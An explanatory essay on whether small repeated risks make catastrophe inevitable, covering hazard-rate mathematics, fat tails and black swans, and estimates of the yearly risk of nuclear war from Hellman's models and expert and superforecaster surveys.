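# Do Small Repeated Risks Make Catastrophe Inevitable? The "Russian Roulette" and "Black Swan" Arguments

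## What are the Russian roulette and black swan arguments?

The Russian roulette and black swan arguments both reach pessimistic conclusions about rare disasters. They concern events such as nuclear war, which have happened too rarely, if at all, for anyone to estimate their frequency from past records. According to the Russian roulette argument, even a small risk of catastrophe makes catastrophe nearly certain if it is repeated enough times. According to the black swan argument, rare and extreme events outside past experience cause most of the harm, so a past without disasters makes the world look safer than it is. The two arguments rest on different premises, so one can be wrong even if the other is right.

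In Russian roulette, a player loads one bullet into a six-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at his own head and pulls the trigger. Martin Hellman applied the game to world politics in *Rethinking National Security*. He is a Stanford engineer, best known as an inventor of public-key cryptography, who has written about nuclear risk since the Cold War. He supposed that the risk of a third world war is only 1 in 500 each year. At that rate, the war would take 500 years to arrive on average. But a child born today can expect to live about 80 years, and over that span the risk is close to the 1 in 6 of a single pull of the trigger.

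If the chance of the war is 1 in 500 each year, the chance of getting through 80 years without it is (499/500)^80, or about 0.85. The chance of war over that period is therefore roughly 15 percent, compared with 16.7 percent for the revolver. The 1 in 500 figure is an assumption, and Hellman asks whether it is too optimistic.

### Risk per period and risk over time

Hellman's 1 in 500 is a probability per period of time, like the chance that a household's pipes burst in a given winter. The figure depends on the period chosen, so the same risk looks far smaller when stated per day than per decade.

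A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given period, provided it has not happened before. Very few people die at the age of 105 because very few live that long, but anyone who does faces a high hazard rate. The hazard rate is the relevant measure for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

Hazard rates can rise, as they do when people age, or fall, or stay constant. Radioactive decay is the usual example of a constant rate, and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, uses it in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). An atom does not wear out, so its chance of decaying in the next hour is the same however long it has lasted. The hazard rate in Russian roulette is also constant if the player spins the cylinder before every shot. If he stops spinning it, the hazard rises with each empty chamber.

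The survival probability is the chance that no catastrophe has happened by a given date. If a large batch of hard drives is installed on the same day, the share still working after five years is roughly a drive's five-year survival probability. Cumulative risk is the chance that the catastrophe happens at least once over a given period, which is one minus the survival probability for that period. A driver's chance of crashing on any one trip is tiny, but the chance of crashing at least once in a lifetime of driving is much larger.

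A state risk grows for as long as a dangerous condition lasts, as it does for a family living on a flood plain. A transition risk comes once, with a particular step, such as having an operation. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, since without deflection a collision by 2030 is more likely than a collision by 2029. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of AI regulation, illustrates both with a mountain climb, where each day spent high up carries one danger and each stretch climbed carries another. A climber who slows down spends more days at altitude but covers the same stretches, so only the first danger increases.

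The roulette comparison is persuasive for state risks because the danger recurs for as long as the condition lasts. A transition risk recurs only if new steps keep coming. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the comparison for superintelligence on related grounds. He argues that developing AI far beyond human ability is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

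### The Russian roulette argument, premise by premise

In its strongest form the argument runs as follows.

1. In every period humanity runs some risk of a catastrophe from which it cannot recover.
2. The hazard rate never falls below some fixed floor above zero, however low that floor lies.
3. The periods keep coming, and nothing except the catastrophe itself ends the exposure.
4. If the hazard rate stays above such a floor, every further period cuts the survival probability by at least a fixed fraction, so the survival probability shrinks towards zero.
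5. Therefore, given enough time, the catastrophe is as close to certain as anyone cares to specify.

Premise 4 is mathematics, and it requires less than people often suppose. The hazard may rise and fall above its floor. The years need not be independent of one another, as coin tosses are, because each year's hazard rate is already conditional on having survived so far. Nor does anyone need to know how high the floor is, although without a number the argument cannot provide a date for the catastrophe.

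Hellman makes the same point in *Nuclear War*, a Cold War essay, using a revolver with more chambers. A player with a 600-chambered revolver can expect to last a hundred times as long as one with six chambers, but will still die if he keeps playing. In Hellman's nuclear version, there are many possible triggers. Small wars can draw in the great powers, and a false alert or a stray missile can start a war that nobody chose. Each of these is unlikely on any given day, but together they add up to a larger yearly risk, which then compounds from year to year.

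Hellman's remedy follows from the floor premise. He thought that freezing the arsenals, or halving them from 50,000 weapons to 25,000, would postpone the war without preventing it, because a smaller hazard is still a hazard. The only way to end the game of Russian roulette is to put down the gun, which for Hellman meant abandoning war as a way of thinking. This very demanding conclusion depends on treating every partial measure as a one-off cut that leaves a constant risk behind. It does not cover a series of cuts that each lower the hazard further.

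Insurers and gamblers have long used the word "ruin" for a loss from which a player cannot recover and after which they can place no further bets. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, point out that a tiny risk looks reasonable as a one-off, and that someone who survives it can use the same reasoning to justify the next. A player who always accepts such risks will eventually be ruined with probability 1.

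### Thin tails, fat tails and black swans

The black swan argument uses the standard deviation, or sigma, which measures how far values typically stray from their average. Strictly, it is the square root of the average squared distance from the average. If a commute takes 30 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 5, a 35-minute trip is ordinary and a 50-minute trip is a four-sigma event. On a bell curve, about 68 percent of values lie within one standard deviation of the average.

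The tails of a distribution are its extremes. As values become more extreme, their probability falls very quickly in a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, but only slowly in a fat-tailed one. The standard fat-tailed example is a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a size falls by a fixed factor each time the size is multiplied by a given number.

Height has thin tails, which means that a huge total comes from several unusual cases together, whereas wealth has fat tails, which means that it comes from one. Scott Alexander, in a *Book Review* of *The Black Swan*, imagines a room of 99 average people joined by the basketball player Yao Ming, who accounts for 1.3 percent of the total height. If the hundredth person is Jeff Bezos instead, he holds 99.99 percent of the wealth. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), a technical book by Nassim Nicholas Taleb, gives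 the example of two strangers. If their heights add up to 4.1 metres, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each, but if their fortunes add up to $36 million, the most likely split is about $35,999,000 and $1,000.

A process with fat tails can look calmer most of the time than one that follows a bell curve. Taleb notes that as the tails fatten to resemble those of financial markets, the share of outcomes within one standard deviation rises from the bell curve's 68 percent to between 75 and 95 percent.

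Europeans believed that all swans were white until they reached Australia and found black ones. Taleb, a former derivatives trader, gave the term "black swan" its current meaning. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan* (2007), he describes a black swan as an event with three features. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. Afterward, people concoct explanations that make it look predictable.

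Taleb's best-known illustration, adapted from Bertrand Russell, appears in the chapter *One Thousand and One Days, or How Not to Be a Sucker*. A farmer feeds a turkey every day for a thousand days, and with each feeding the bird grows more confident that humans have its interests at heart. On the Wednesday before Thanksgiving, it is killed. Its confidence peaks just when the danger is greatest, so the record of feedings is worse than useless as a guide. The butcher expects the killing, so it is a black swan only for the turkey. Taleb holds that whether an event is a black swan always depends on what the observer knows.

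Nuclear war therefore isn't a black swan by Taleb's definition, because governments have planned for it and Hellman has warned of it for decades. Udland (2014), in *Nassim Taleb*, made the same objection to a quarterly chart of "black swan" risks issued by the bank Société Générale, since acknowledging that an event is possible disqualifies it. Taleb's *Glossary* has a separate entry for gray swans, which are extreme events, such as earthquakes and market crashes, that people can partly allow for but whose odds they can't calculate precisely. Nuclear war fits that definition, although a particular route into one might still be a black swan to the people it surprised. The black swan argument also covers gray swans, because people can badly misjudge the odds of a familiar danger.

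That argument can also be set out in steps.

1. Some kinds of harm have fat tails, so a few enormous events account for most of the total.
2. Enormous events are rare, and a record of ordinary length will usually contain none of the worst.
3. People judge the danger from that record, either by counting past disasters or by fitting a bell curve to them.
4. Counting gives a chance of zero to whatever has not yet happened, and the bell curve gives a chance close to zero to anything far from the average.
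5. Therefore the true chance of an extreme catastrophe is higher than the usual estimate, and a calm record is poor evidence of safety.

More data would help, but collecting enough can take years. Taleb (2008) estimates in *The Fourth Quadrant* that confirming the frequency of a once-in-1,000-days event takes about 3,000 days of observation, and that a once-in-5,000-days event needs 15,000 or more. Probability estimates for rarer events therefore rely more on theory.

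The argument depends on premise 1 more than it seems to. Without fat tails, a short record shows only that the odds are uncertain, and the true chance could as easily be below the estimate as above it.

Alexander raises a different worry, about Taleb's distrust of theory. He imagines a Californian who collects $1 from a friend on every dry day and pays the friend $1,000 whenever it rains. The Californian wins every day for months, and only someone with a theory of the weather can see that the bet is bad. Taleb would hardly defend the bet, but the example shows that correcting for a misleading record requires a better model, even if models are fragile.

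### Where the arguments part and where they join

In the Russian roulette argument, the number of chambers in the gun is known, and the risk accumulates over many pulls of the trigger. In the black swan argument, the count of chambers is wrong, so the risk has been misjudged. The two arguments are independent, because a precisely known risk with no fat tail will still kill a player who never stops, and a badly misjudged risk can ruin someone who takes it once.

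The two arguments are somewhat in tension. Taleb uses the term "ludic fallacy" for reasoning about life from casino games, which have fixed rules and known odds. Russian roulette is that kind of game, because the revolver's chambers can be counted. Anyone persuaded by the black swan argument should therefore distrust a precise risk estimate such as 1 in 500, as well as an estimate of zero.

Still, the two arguments combine easily, and Taleb and colleagues use both. Underestimating the yearly hazard has a compounding effect, because the calculation repeats the error every year. If the real hazard is several times the estimate, the catastrophe arrives, on average, several times sooner than expected.

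The effect looks most dramatic where the official estimate is zero, because the Russian roulette argument doesn't apply to a risk of zero but does apply after any upward correction. But doubt about a hazard does not compound with repetition as the hazard itself does. Suppose there is a 1% chance that experts are wrong to call an activity perfectly safe. Repeating the activity forever can raise the total risk to at most 1%, because there is a 99% chance that it carries no risk at all.

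The argument therefore depends largely on whether the hazard stays above a floor. *Survival Strategies* (2008), a discussion of how long data and other things can last, starts from the result that with any constant yearly chance of survival below 1, the chance of surviving falls toward zero in the long run. It concludes that the yearly chance has to improve. Anders Sandberg, in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, finds that indefinite survival is possible if the hazard falls fast enough. Catastrophe would then not be inevitable, even if the risk never reached zero.

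If the claim is about a lifetime or a century instead of eternity, the argument needs a second premise, that someone can estimate the hazard. Ord told Andy Fitch in an interview that accurately estimating a one percent chance might take a thousand trials, and existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, allows none. Hellman concedes in a later article that nobody can tell a one percent yearly risk of nuclear war from a two percent one, but maintains that upper and lower bounds can be estimated. Bounds would be enough for most purposes, unless they are so wide that the risk could be either reassuringly low or disastrously high.

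Finally, whether the tail is fat is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one kind of disaster to another. Taleb and colleagues classify heart attacks as thin-tailed, since no single day could account for 99 percent of a year's total. They classify pandemics and financial crises as fat-tailed, since one event can outweigh all the others. Classifying other disasters this way requires data on the largest cases, which are the rarest.

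## When does a small repeated risk add up to near certainty?

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is p in every year that humanity reaches without one. The chance of surviving the first year is 1 − p. To survive two years, humanity must survive the first and then the second, so the chance is (1 − p) × (1 − p). After n years the survival probability is (1 − p)^n, and the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

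When p is small, the survival probability (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), where e is about 2.718, because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p (for a 1% hazard it is −0.01005). Survival therefore depends almost entirely on the product pn. An annual hazard of 1 in 100 for 50 years and one of 1 in 1,000 for 500 years both have a pn of 0.5, and both leave a survival probability of about 61%.

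The exact cumulative risks for four constant hazards are:

| Yearly hazard | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 86.7% | 99.9999998% |

If the hazard is cut to a tenth, it takes roughly ten times as long to reach the same cumulative risk. When the hazard is constant, the chance of surviving a given period does not depend on how the period is divided, so measuring in decades instead of years changes nothing as long as p is converted too. For example, 1% a year is the same hazard as 9.6% a decade. Ord makes this point about AI agents working through long tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*

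### Why "p times n" fails

Many people skip the formula and multiply the yearly risk by the number of years, which works well when the product is small. Hellman does this in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), a handout for his Stanford course, where a yearly risk of one in 10,000 becomes roughly 1% over a century. But multiplying would turn a 1% yearly risk into 100% over 100 years and an impossible 200% over 200 years. Hellman notes that the correct figure for 100 years is about 63%.

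The product pn is the average number of events, which differs from the chance of at least one. If a river has a 1% chance of flooding each year, it floods once per century on average. But about 37% of centuries have no flood, 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more. The chance of at least one flood in a century is therefore about 63%, and the average reaches one only because some centuries have several. If a catastrophe can happen only once, pn overstates its risk by counting repeats that cannot happen.

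A small, constant risk p per period becomes a near certainty once the number of periods, n, is several times 1/p. The cumulative risk reaches 50% when pn is about 0.7, 95% when it is 3, and 99% when it is 4.6. At a risk of 1% a year, it reaches 50% after 69 years and 99% after about 460. The average wait for the catastrophe is 100 years, but it happens sooner in 63% of cases because a few very long waits raise the average.

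### When the hazard changes from year to year

If the hazard varies from year to year, the survival probability is still the product of the yearly chances of survival, (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) and so on. The yearly hazards add up to the cumulative hazard, H, and when each is small, the survival probability is approximately e^(−H). *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a statistical review of research on extreme old age, makes this formula exact even for large hazards by replacing each h in the sum with −ln(1 − h).

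The probability of long-run survival shrinks to zero if H grows without limit, but levels off above zero if H levels off at a finite total. Statisticians call the share that never fails the "cure fraction", a term also used in medicine for the share of patients who never relapse. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies this condition to civilisation and concludes that a catastrophe is avoidable only if, roughly speaking, the world eventually grows ever safer.

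A falling hazard doesn't always prevent eventual catastrophe, however. Suppose the hazard in year t is 1/(t+1), so it is a half in the first year, a third in the second and a quarter in the third. The yearly chances of survival are then 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. When these are multiplied, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving a 1/(n+1) chance of surviving n years. That chance is 1% after 99 years and 0.1% after 999. The yearly hazard has also fallen to 0.1% by then and will eventually drop below any positive floor, but the chance of survival still goes to zero. The Russian roulette argument therefore doesn't strictly need a floor, because it also holds when the hazard falls too slowly.

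Squaring the hazard makes it 1/(t+1)^2, which is a quarter, a ninth and a sixteenth in the first three years. The chance of surviving year t is then t/(t+1) multiplied by (t+2)/(t+1). Over n years, the first fraction multiplies out to 1/(n+1), as before, and the second to (n+2)/2. The chance of surviving all n years is therefore (n+2)/(2(n+1)), which is 54.5% after ten years and 50.5% after a hundred. It approaches one half as n grows, so there is an even chance of surviving forever, although every year carries some risk.

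The boundary lies at hazards that fall in proportion to 1/t. *Survival Strategies* shows that if the hazard falls as any steeper power of t, there is some chance of lasting forever, though perhaps a tiny one. If the hazard is 10% in the first year and then falls roughly as 1/t^1.01, the proof implies that this chance is at most about 1 in 38,000.

Faster declines in the hazard give a much higher chance of long-run survival. If the hazard starts at 10% and halves each period, the chances of surviving successive periods are 90%, 95%, 97.5% and so on, and the chance of surviving all of them is about 81%. The hazards add up to only 20%, so an endless future carries about as much danger as two periods at the starting level. Whether real hazards fall like this is an empirical question.

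### What independence has to do with it

Multiplying the yearly survival probabilities doesn't require the years to be independent, because each year's hazard is already conditional on survival so far. If that conditional hazard is always at least f, the probability of surviving n years is at most (1 − f)^n.

Compounding a yearly risk as if each year were independent gives the wrong answer when the figure expresses doubt about whether a hazard exists. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new bridge is too weak for a loaded lorry. Compounding that over a hundred identical lorries gives a 63% chance of collapse, but the true chance stays at 1% because every crossing depends on the same unknown strength. Once one lorry has crossed safely, the risk to the rest is zero (ignoring wear), so the risk per crossing does not stay above any positive minimum.

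Crises that come in clusters fall between these extremes. Imagine that every century has an even chance of being calm, with no risk at all, or troubled, with a hazard of 2% a year. A forecaster who used the average hazard of 1% a year would put the risk for a century at 63%. Calculating the two kinds of century separately gives 43%, since half of all centuries are harmless. Over ten centuries, the cumulative risk is still 99.7%. Clustering tends to delay catastrophe, but the hazard doesn't have to stay above a floor every year for catastrophe to become nearly certain, as long as dangerous periods keep coming back.

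Clustering can also increase the danger when one disaster weakens a society before the next. In *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, Sandberg considers a population that recovers slowly, so a smaller disaster can wipe it out before it has recovered. Over periods much longer than the recovery, his simple model still gives an exponential decline in the chance of survival, with a somewhat higher hazard. He adds that strongly correlated events can make the average survival curve misleading, and that ecologists generally find that correlated bad conditions raise the risk of extinction because they can last longer than a population takes to recover.

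Dependence is most dangerous where safety relies on backups. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), on living permanently away from Earth, uses the example of a design target of a 99% chance of surviving a century, which allows a risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year. Suppose a settlement has two life-support units, each of which fails once every ten years on average. If repairs take seven days, both units will be out at once at a rate of 3.84 in 10,000 a year, which is too high to meet the target if every such outage is fatal. One-day repairs reduce the rate to 0.55 in 10,000 a year.

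Those figures assume that the units fail independently. A shared power fault that disabled both once in 10,000 years would use up the entire allowance, however quickly the crew made repairs. *Survival Strategies* extends the idea to an archive that adds a hard drive every year. If the drives fail independently, the data have about a 29% chance of lasting forever, even if each drive has a 50% chance of failing in a given year. But if there is any constant yearly chance of an event that destroys every copy at once, the chance of lasting forever is zero.

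### Many actors with a small risk each

Risks compound the same way when they are simultaneous. In his handout, Hellman supposes that a modern nuclear power plant has at most a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure each year. If 10,000 such plants surrounded a town, the yearly risk could reach about 1 in 100.

The physician John Sotos applies this reasoning to the spread of dangerous biotechnology in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2018). In his model, E is the number of people, groups or states with the means to end civilisation, and P is the probability that any one of them uses it in a given year, by intention or by accident. He assumes that they act independently and that the first use is always fatal. The probability that civilisation survives y years is then (1 − P)^(Ey), so a thousand actors pose the same risk in one year as a single actor does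 over a thousand years. The cumulative risk reaches 50% after about 0.7/(EP) years, which is the median lifetime.

Sotos puts E, the number of people able to end civilisation, at about 2 for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilisation to have a median lifetime of at least 1,000 years, P, the yearly chance that each of them does so, can be no more than 0.00035, or about 1 in 2,900. If biotechnology raised E to 10,000, the same lifetime would require a P of about 7 in 100 million. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) imagines 3,000 molecular biologists who know how to collapse civilisation, each with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so every year. The median lifetime would then be 231 years, or 23 years if there were 30,000 such biologists.

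These times get shorter still if E, the number of capable actors, grows. At 1% growth a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190. The calculation can also include actors with unequal risks by counting someone with six times the usual P as six people, as long as nobody's yearly risk exceeds about 10%.

The model's weak point is that it replaces one unknown hazard with the product of two unknown numbers, E and P. To estimate E, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million author names, about 180,000 of them on five or more papers. Combining 180,000 people with a P of one in a million would give a median lifetime of under four years. But knowing standard genetic methods falls far short of being able to build and release a civilisation-ending microbe, and Sotos accepts that far fewer people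 were engineering organisms at all. The model does establish that if ten times as many people gain the capability, each must become ten times less likely to use it for the risk to stay the same.

Sotos argues that E can stay above zero for thousands of years even if no single weapon goes unanswered for that long. Each new method of attack may work only until someone develops a defence, but E never reaches zero if another method has always appeared by then. This is a reason to expect the hazard to stay above some minimum level, though it assumes that no one ever finds a general defence.

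Sotos's assumption of independence may also exaggerate the danger. Suppose 1,000 actors each have a yearly P of one in a million, but all of them would act in the same rare crisis and none at any other time. The yearly risk to civilisation is then one in a million, instead of the one in a thousand it would be if they acted independently. For a given E and P, shared causes reduce the risk when a single failure is enough for disaster, though they increase it when every backup must fail. Sotos also remarks that any spread in P around its average makes survival less likely. This is true when P differs between actors, but false when all the actors share the same unknown P.

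The 2021 paper uses the model to argue that superintelligent AI would matter little, because adding one actor to the 3,000 biologists shortens civilisation's median lifetime by only 28 days. That result assumes that the AI is no more dangerous than a biologist. Sotos also considers an AI with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, equivalent to about 50,000 biologists, but argues that this many people with the same capability will probably exist before such an AI does. Without those additional people, the same formula implies that the AI would matter a lot, because adding it to the original 3,000 biologists cuts the median from 231 years to about 13.

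### "Eventually" is not a date

The argument so far can prove that a catastrophe will eventually happen without showing that it will happen soon. With the earlier hazard of 1/(t+1), catastrophe is certain and has an even chance of happening in the first year, yet the average wait is infinite because the rare long waits are so long.

A constant hazard of one in a million a year adds up to a cumulative risk of 0.1% over 1,000 years, 1% over 10,000 and 9.5% over 100,000. The risk reaches 50% after about 693,000 years, more than a hundred times the length of recorded history. Natural extinction may be about this unlikely. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) infer from the long survival of the genus *Homo* that the yearly chance is probably below one in 870,000. Asteroids and supervolcanoes will therefore end humanity eventually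 unless someone learns to stop them, but this gives people alive today little reason to change their plans. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's condition for survival covers only human-made catastrophes, not natural ones like these.

The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, put the chance of human extinction at 0.1% a year. *Extinction risk and longtermism* calculates that if this rate stayed constant, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century, but a 99.3% chance of going extinct within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The essay accepts the first figure as plausible but rejects the other two as far too pessimistic, because extending a single rate over thousands of years would be right only for someone sure that the rate is fixed. That assumption matters little over a century but determines the result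 over 10,000 years.

The longer the period, the lower the risk must be for survival to remain likely. Bostrom has described a future in which humanity stays on Earth for another billion years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long requires a constant risk below about two in a million per century. Many of the writers who stress humanity's long-term future put the risk for this century at 15 to 20 percent. Even a risk of one in a million per year, which looks safe over 10,000 years, is roughly 50 times too high. At that rate, the chance of surviving a billion years is e^(−1000), a decimal point followed by more than 400 zeros.

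## What does the nuclear record show about a small yearly risk?

In 1960 C. P. Snow, a British novelist trained as a physicist, called nuclear war within ten years a "mathematical certainty". He reasoned that if enough states built enough weapons, some would go off through accident, folly or madness. No nuclear war occurred in those ten years.

Snow overestimated the risk. For war to be 99% likely within a decade, the yearly risk would have to be about 37%. At 1% a year, the risk over ten years is under 10%, so a decade without war is little evidence against a yearly risk that small.

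In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) still holds that nuclear war is inevitable unless the world stops taking the repeated risk. Because he sets no deadline, a decade without nuclear war can't refute his claim, and the case for acting soon rests on his estimate of the yearly risk.

### Hellman's estimate, step by step

No war between two nuclear-armed states has become a nuclear war, so Hellman could not estimate the risk by counting past cases. Instead, he broke the path to nuclear war into steps, as engineers do for reactor accidents. He was working alone, so he kept the job manageable by considering only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba. His course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, sets out four steps.

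1. Something happens that could start a crisis. Hellman found three such events between 1960 and 2010: the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Three events in 50 years make 6% a year.
2. The event becomes a major crisis. Only the first of the three did, so he used one in three. That makes 2% a year.
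3. The crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon. He put the chance at 10% to 50%, which gives 0.2% to 1% a year.
4. Nuclear use grows into full-scale war. He again used 10% to 50%, which gives 0.02% to 0.5% a year.

Over 80 years, the third step implies a 15% to 55% risk of nuclear use, and the fourth implies a 1.6% to 33% risk of full-scale war. Hellman regards these as lower bounds because wars can also start in places other than Cuba.

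The estimate from the first two steps rests on a single crisis. Multiplying three initiating events in 50 years by one crisis per three events gives one crisis in 50 years, or 2% a year. The number of initiating events cancels out, so a historian who found six, only one of which became a crisis, would get the same 2%. Hellman accepts that 1% or 4% a year would be just as defensible, though neither would change his conclusion much.

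The third step is the weakest. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1 in 100, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman set the two low opinions aside. With Bundy's figure, the risk of nuclear use would be 0.02% a year, or 1.6% over 80 years, compared with 55% over 80 years at the top of Hellman's range.

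He discounted the optimists because they did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an American invasion. But historians also learned later that, before Kennedy announced the blockade, the Soviet leadership had instructed its commander in Cuba not to use any nuclear weapon. It is unclear how reassuring this is, because a few days later Soviet officers in Cuba broke a standing order and shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

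Hellman (2020) makes a simpler argument in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, where he tries to estimate the yearly risk only to within a factor of ten. He argues that 10% a year is too high, because the chance of getting through 60 years of nuclear deterrence would then have been less than 1 in 500. He considers 0.1% too low, because present policies could then be expected to last about 1,000 years. He therefore settles on 1% a year, with a range of roughly 0.3% to 3%.

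The lower bound depends on the same disputed judgement as the third step. Hellman assumes one crisis as severe as 1962 about every 60 years, and puts the chance that such a crisis ends in full-scale war at more than 10%. At exactly 10%, those crises contribute only 0.17% a year. The rest of the 1% has to come from a higher chance of war in those crises or from lesser crises. In *An existential discussion*, a debate in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), Hellman expects about 100 lesser crises in 1,000 years, comparable to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 or the Russo-Georgian war of 2008. To bring the total to 1% a year, each would need about an 8% chance of ending in full-scale nuclear war, which is hard to believe of the war in Georgia. To bring it to 0.3%, each would need only about a 1.3% chance, so the bottom of Hellman's range is much easier to defend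 than the middle.

### One pull in fifteen years, then one a year

At 1% a year, the risk over fifteen years is about 14%, close to the 1 in 6 risk of pulling the trigger once in Russian roulette. On that basis, Hellman wrote in October 2022 that the world had been playing nuclear roulette about once every fifteen years since the Cold War. He thought the world was playing about once a year after Russia invaded Ukraine.

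Pulling the trigger once a year in Russian roulette carries an annual risk of 17%. Over 80 years, that risk would make nuclear war almost certain, but Hellman meant it to apply only while the fighting in Ukraine lasted. His figure is a judgement. He cites William Perry, a former US defence secretary, who believed that the risk of someone using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine was higher than it had been during the Cuban missile crisis.

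Four years of war without nuclear use do little to test Hellman's claim. Even if he was right, the chance of reaching 2026 safely was about 48%, the same as surviving four pulls of the trigger in Russian roulette.

### What other methods give

Hellman's model begins with political crises, but a war could also begin with a false alarm. In 1960 an American early warning system reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty, and officers eventually worked out that it had detected the moon rising. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimated the chance that the United States or Russia would launch because it wrongly believed it was under attack.

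Barrett and colleagues drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must coincide for a disaster to happen. A false signal must look serious enough for officers to call a threat conference, then reach the level at which the president must decide. The leaders must then choose to launch before anyone has identified the mistake. Barrett and colleagues took the frequency of false alarms from American records for 1977 to 1983. They assumed that both countries wait for satellite and radar sensors to agree in calm periods, but act on only one of the two in a crisis. Most of the inputs were uncertain, so they gave each a range and ran the model many times with values drawn from those ranges.

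Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019), a review by a research organisation, reports the result as a median of 0.9% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. Over 80 years, those limits compound to risks of 1.6% and 99.7%. The interval is wide partly because no one has data on how often leaders would believe a false alarm and fire.

Some estimates come from surveys of experts rather than from models. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar published a survey in which the median expert gave a 10% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within five years. A 2008 survey by Oxford researchers implied a yearly risk of 0.39% for a nuclear war that kills at least a million people, and 0.011% for human extinction from one. In 2015, national security experts gave about a 5% chance of a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia within 20 years.

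"Superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on world events, usually give lower figures. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters about the chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing at least ten million people by 2045. The median was 5% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters, according to *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar on the survey. The experts know more about the weapons and the superforecasters have better records on questions that resolve within a year or two, but neither group has a record of forecasting nuclear wars. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study that compared the same two kinds of forecaster, on the grounds that policymakers act on forecasts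 of escalation whether or not they call them forecasts.

The most pessimistic recent figure comes from David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics. In the Scientific American interview *Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a ‘theory of everything’* (2026), he raises a Cold War estimate of 1% a year to 2%, citing the end of arms control treaties, the spread of nuclear weapons and the war in Ukraine. He says his children's "mean lifetime" may therefore be about 35 years. That is the half-life, the time by which the cumulative risk reaches 50%. The average wait at 2% a year is 50 years. Three laureates used the correct term in July in the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Renewed Warning* (2026), which put the "half-life of our civilization" at 34 years.

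The table converts these estimates to a common form. It assumes a constant hazard over 80 years, which few of the forecasters claimed.

| Estimate | Event | Yearly hazard | Risk over 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban crisis model | Use of a nuclear weapon | 0.2–1% | 15–55% |
| Cuban crisis model | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.02–0.5% | 1.6–33% |
| Hellman's simpler argument | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.3–3% | 21–91% |
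| False-alarm model, 2013 | US–Russian war by mistake | 0.9% (0.02–7%) | 51% (1.6–99.7%) |
| Lugar's experts, 2005 | Any nuclear attack | 2.1% | 81% |
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Nuclear war killing a million or more | 0.39% | 27% |
| Security experts, 2015 | NATO–Russian nuclear exchange | 0.24% | 18% |
| Superforecasters, 2018 | Fatal nuclear attack by a state | 0.4% | 27% |
| Nuclear experts, 2024 | Ten million or more deaths | 0.24% | 18% |
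| Superforecasters, 2024 | Ten million or more deaths | 0.05% | 4% |
| Gross, 2026 | Nuclear war | 2% | 80% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different events, and the use of a single bomb is more likely than a war that kills ten million people. But the experts and superforecasters in the 2024 survey answered the same question, and their estimates still differed by a factor of five. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance of a catastrophe on that scale would reach 50% after about 280 years by the experts' estimate and about 1,400 years by the superforecasters'. At Gross's 2% a year, the chance of war would reach 50% within the lifetime of most people now alive.

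The agreement around 1% is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the estimates share a source. Barrett and colleagues took part of their crisis probability from Hellman. Perry told Hellman in 2021 that he agreed with the 1% figure. According to Mahabahu, an online magazine that covered the Lindau meeting, Gross starts from a 1% estimate attributed to Perry. Perry may well have reached that figure independently, but these are not three separate measurements.

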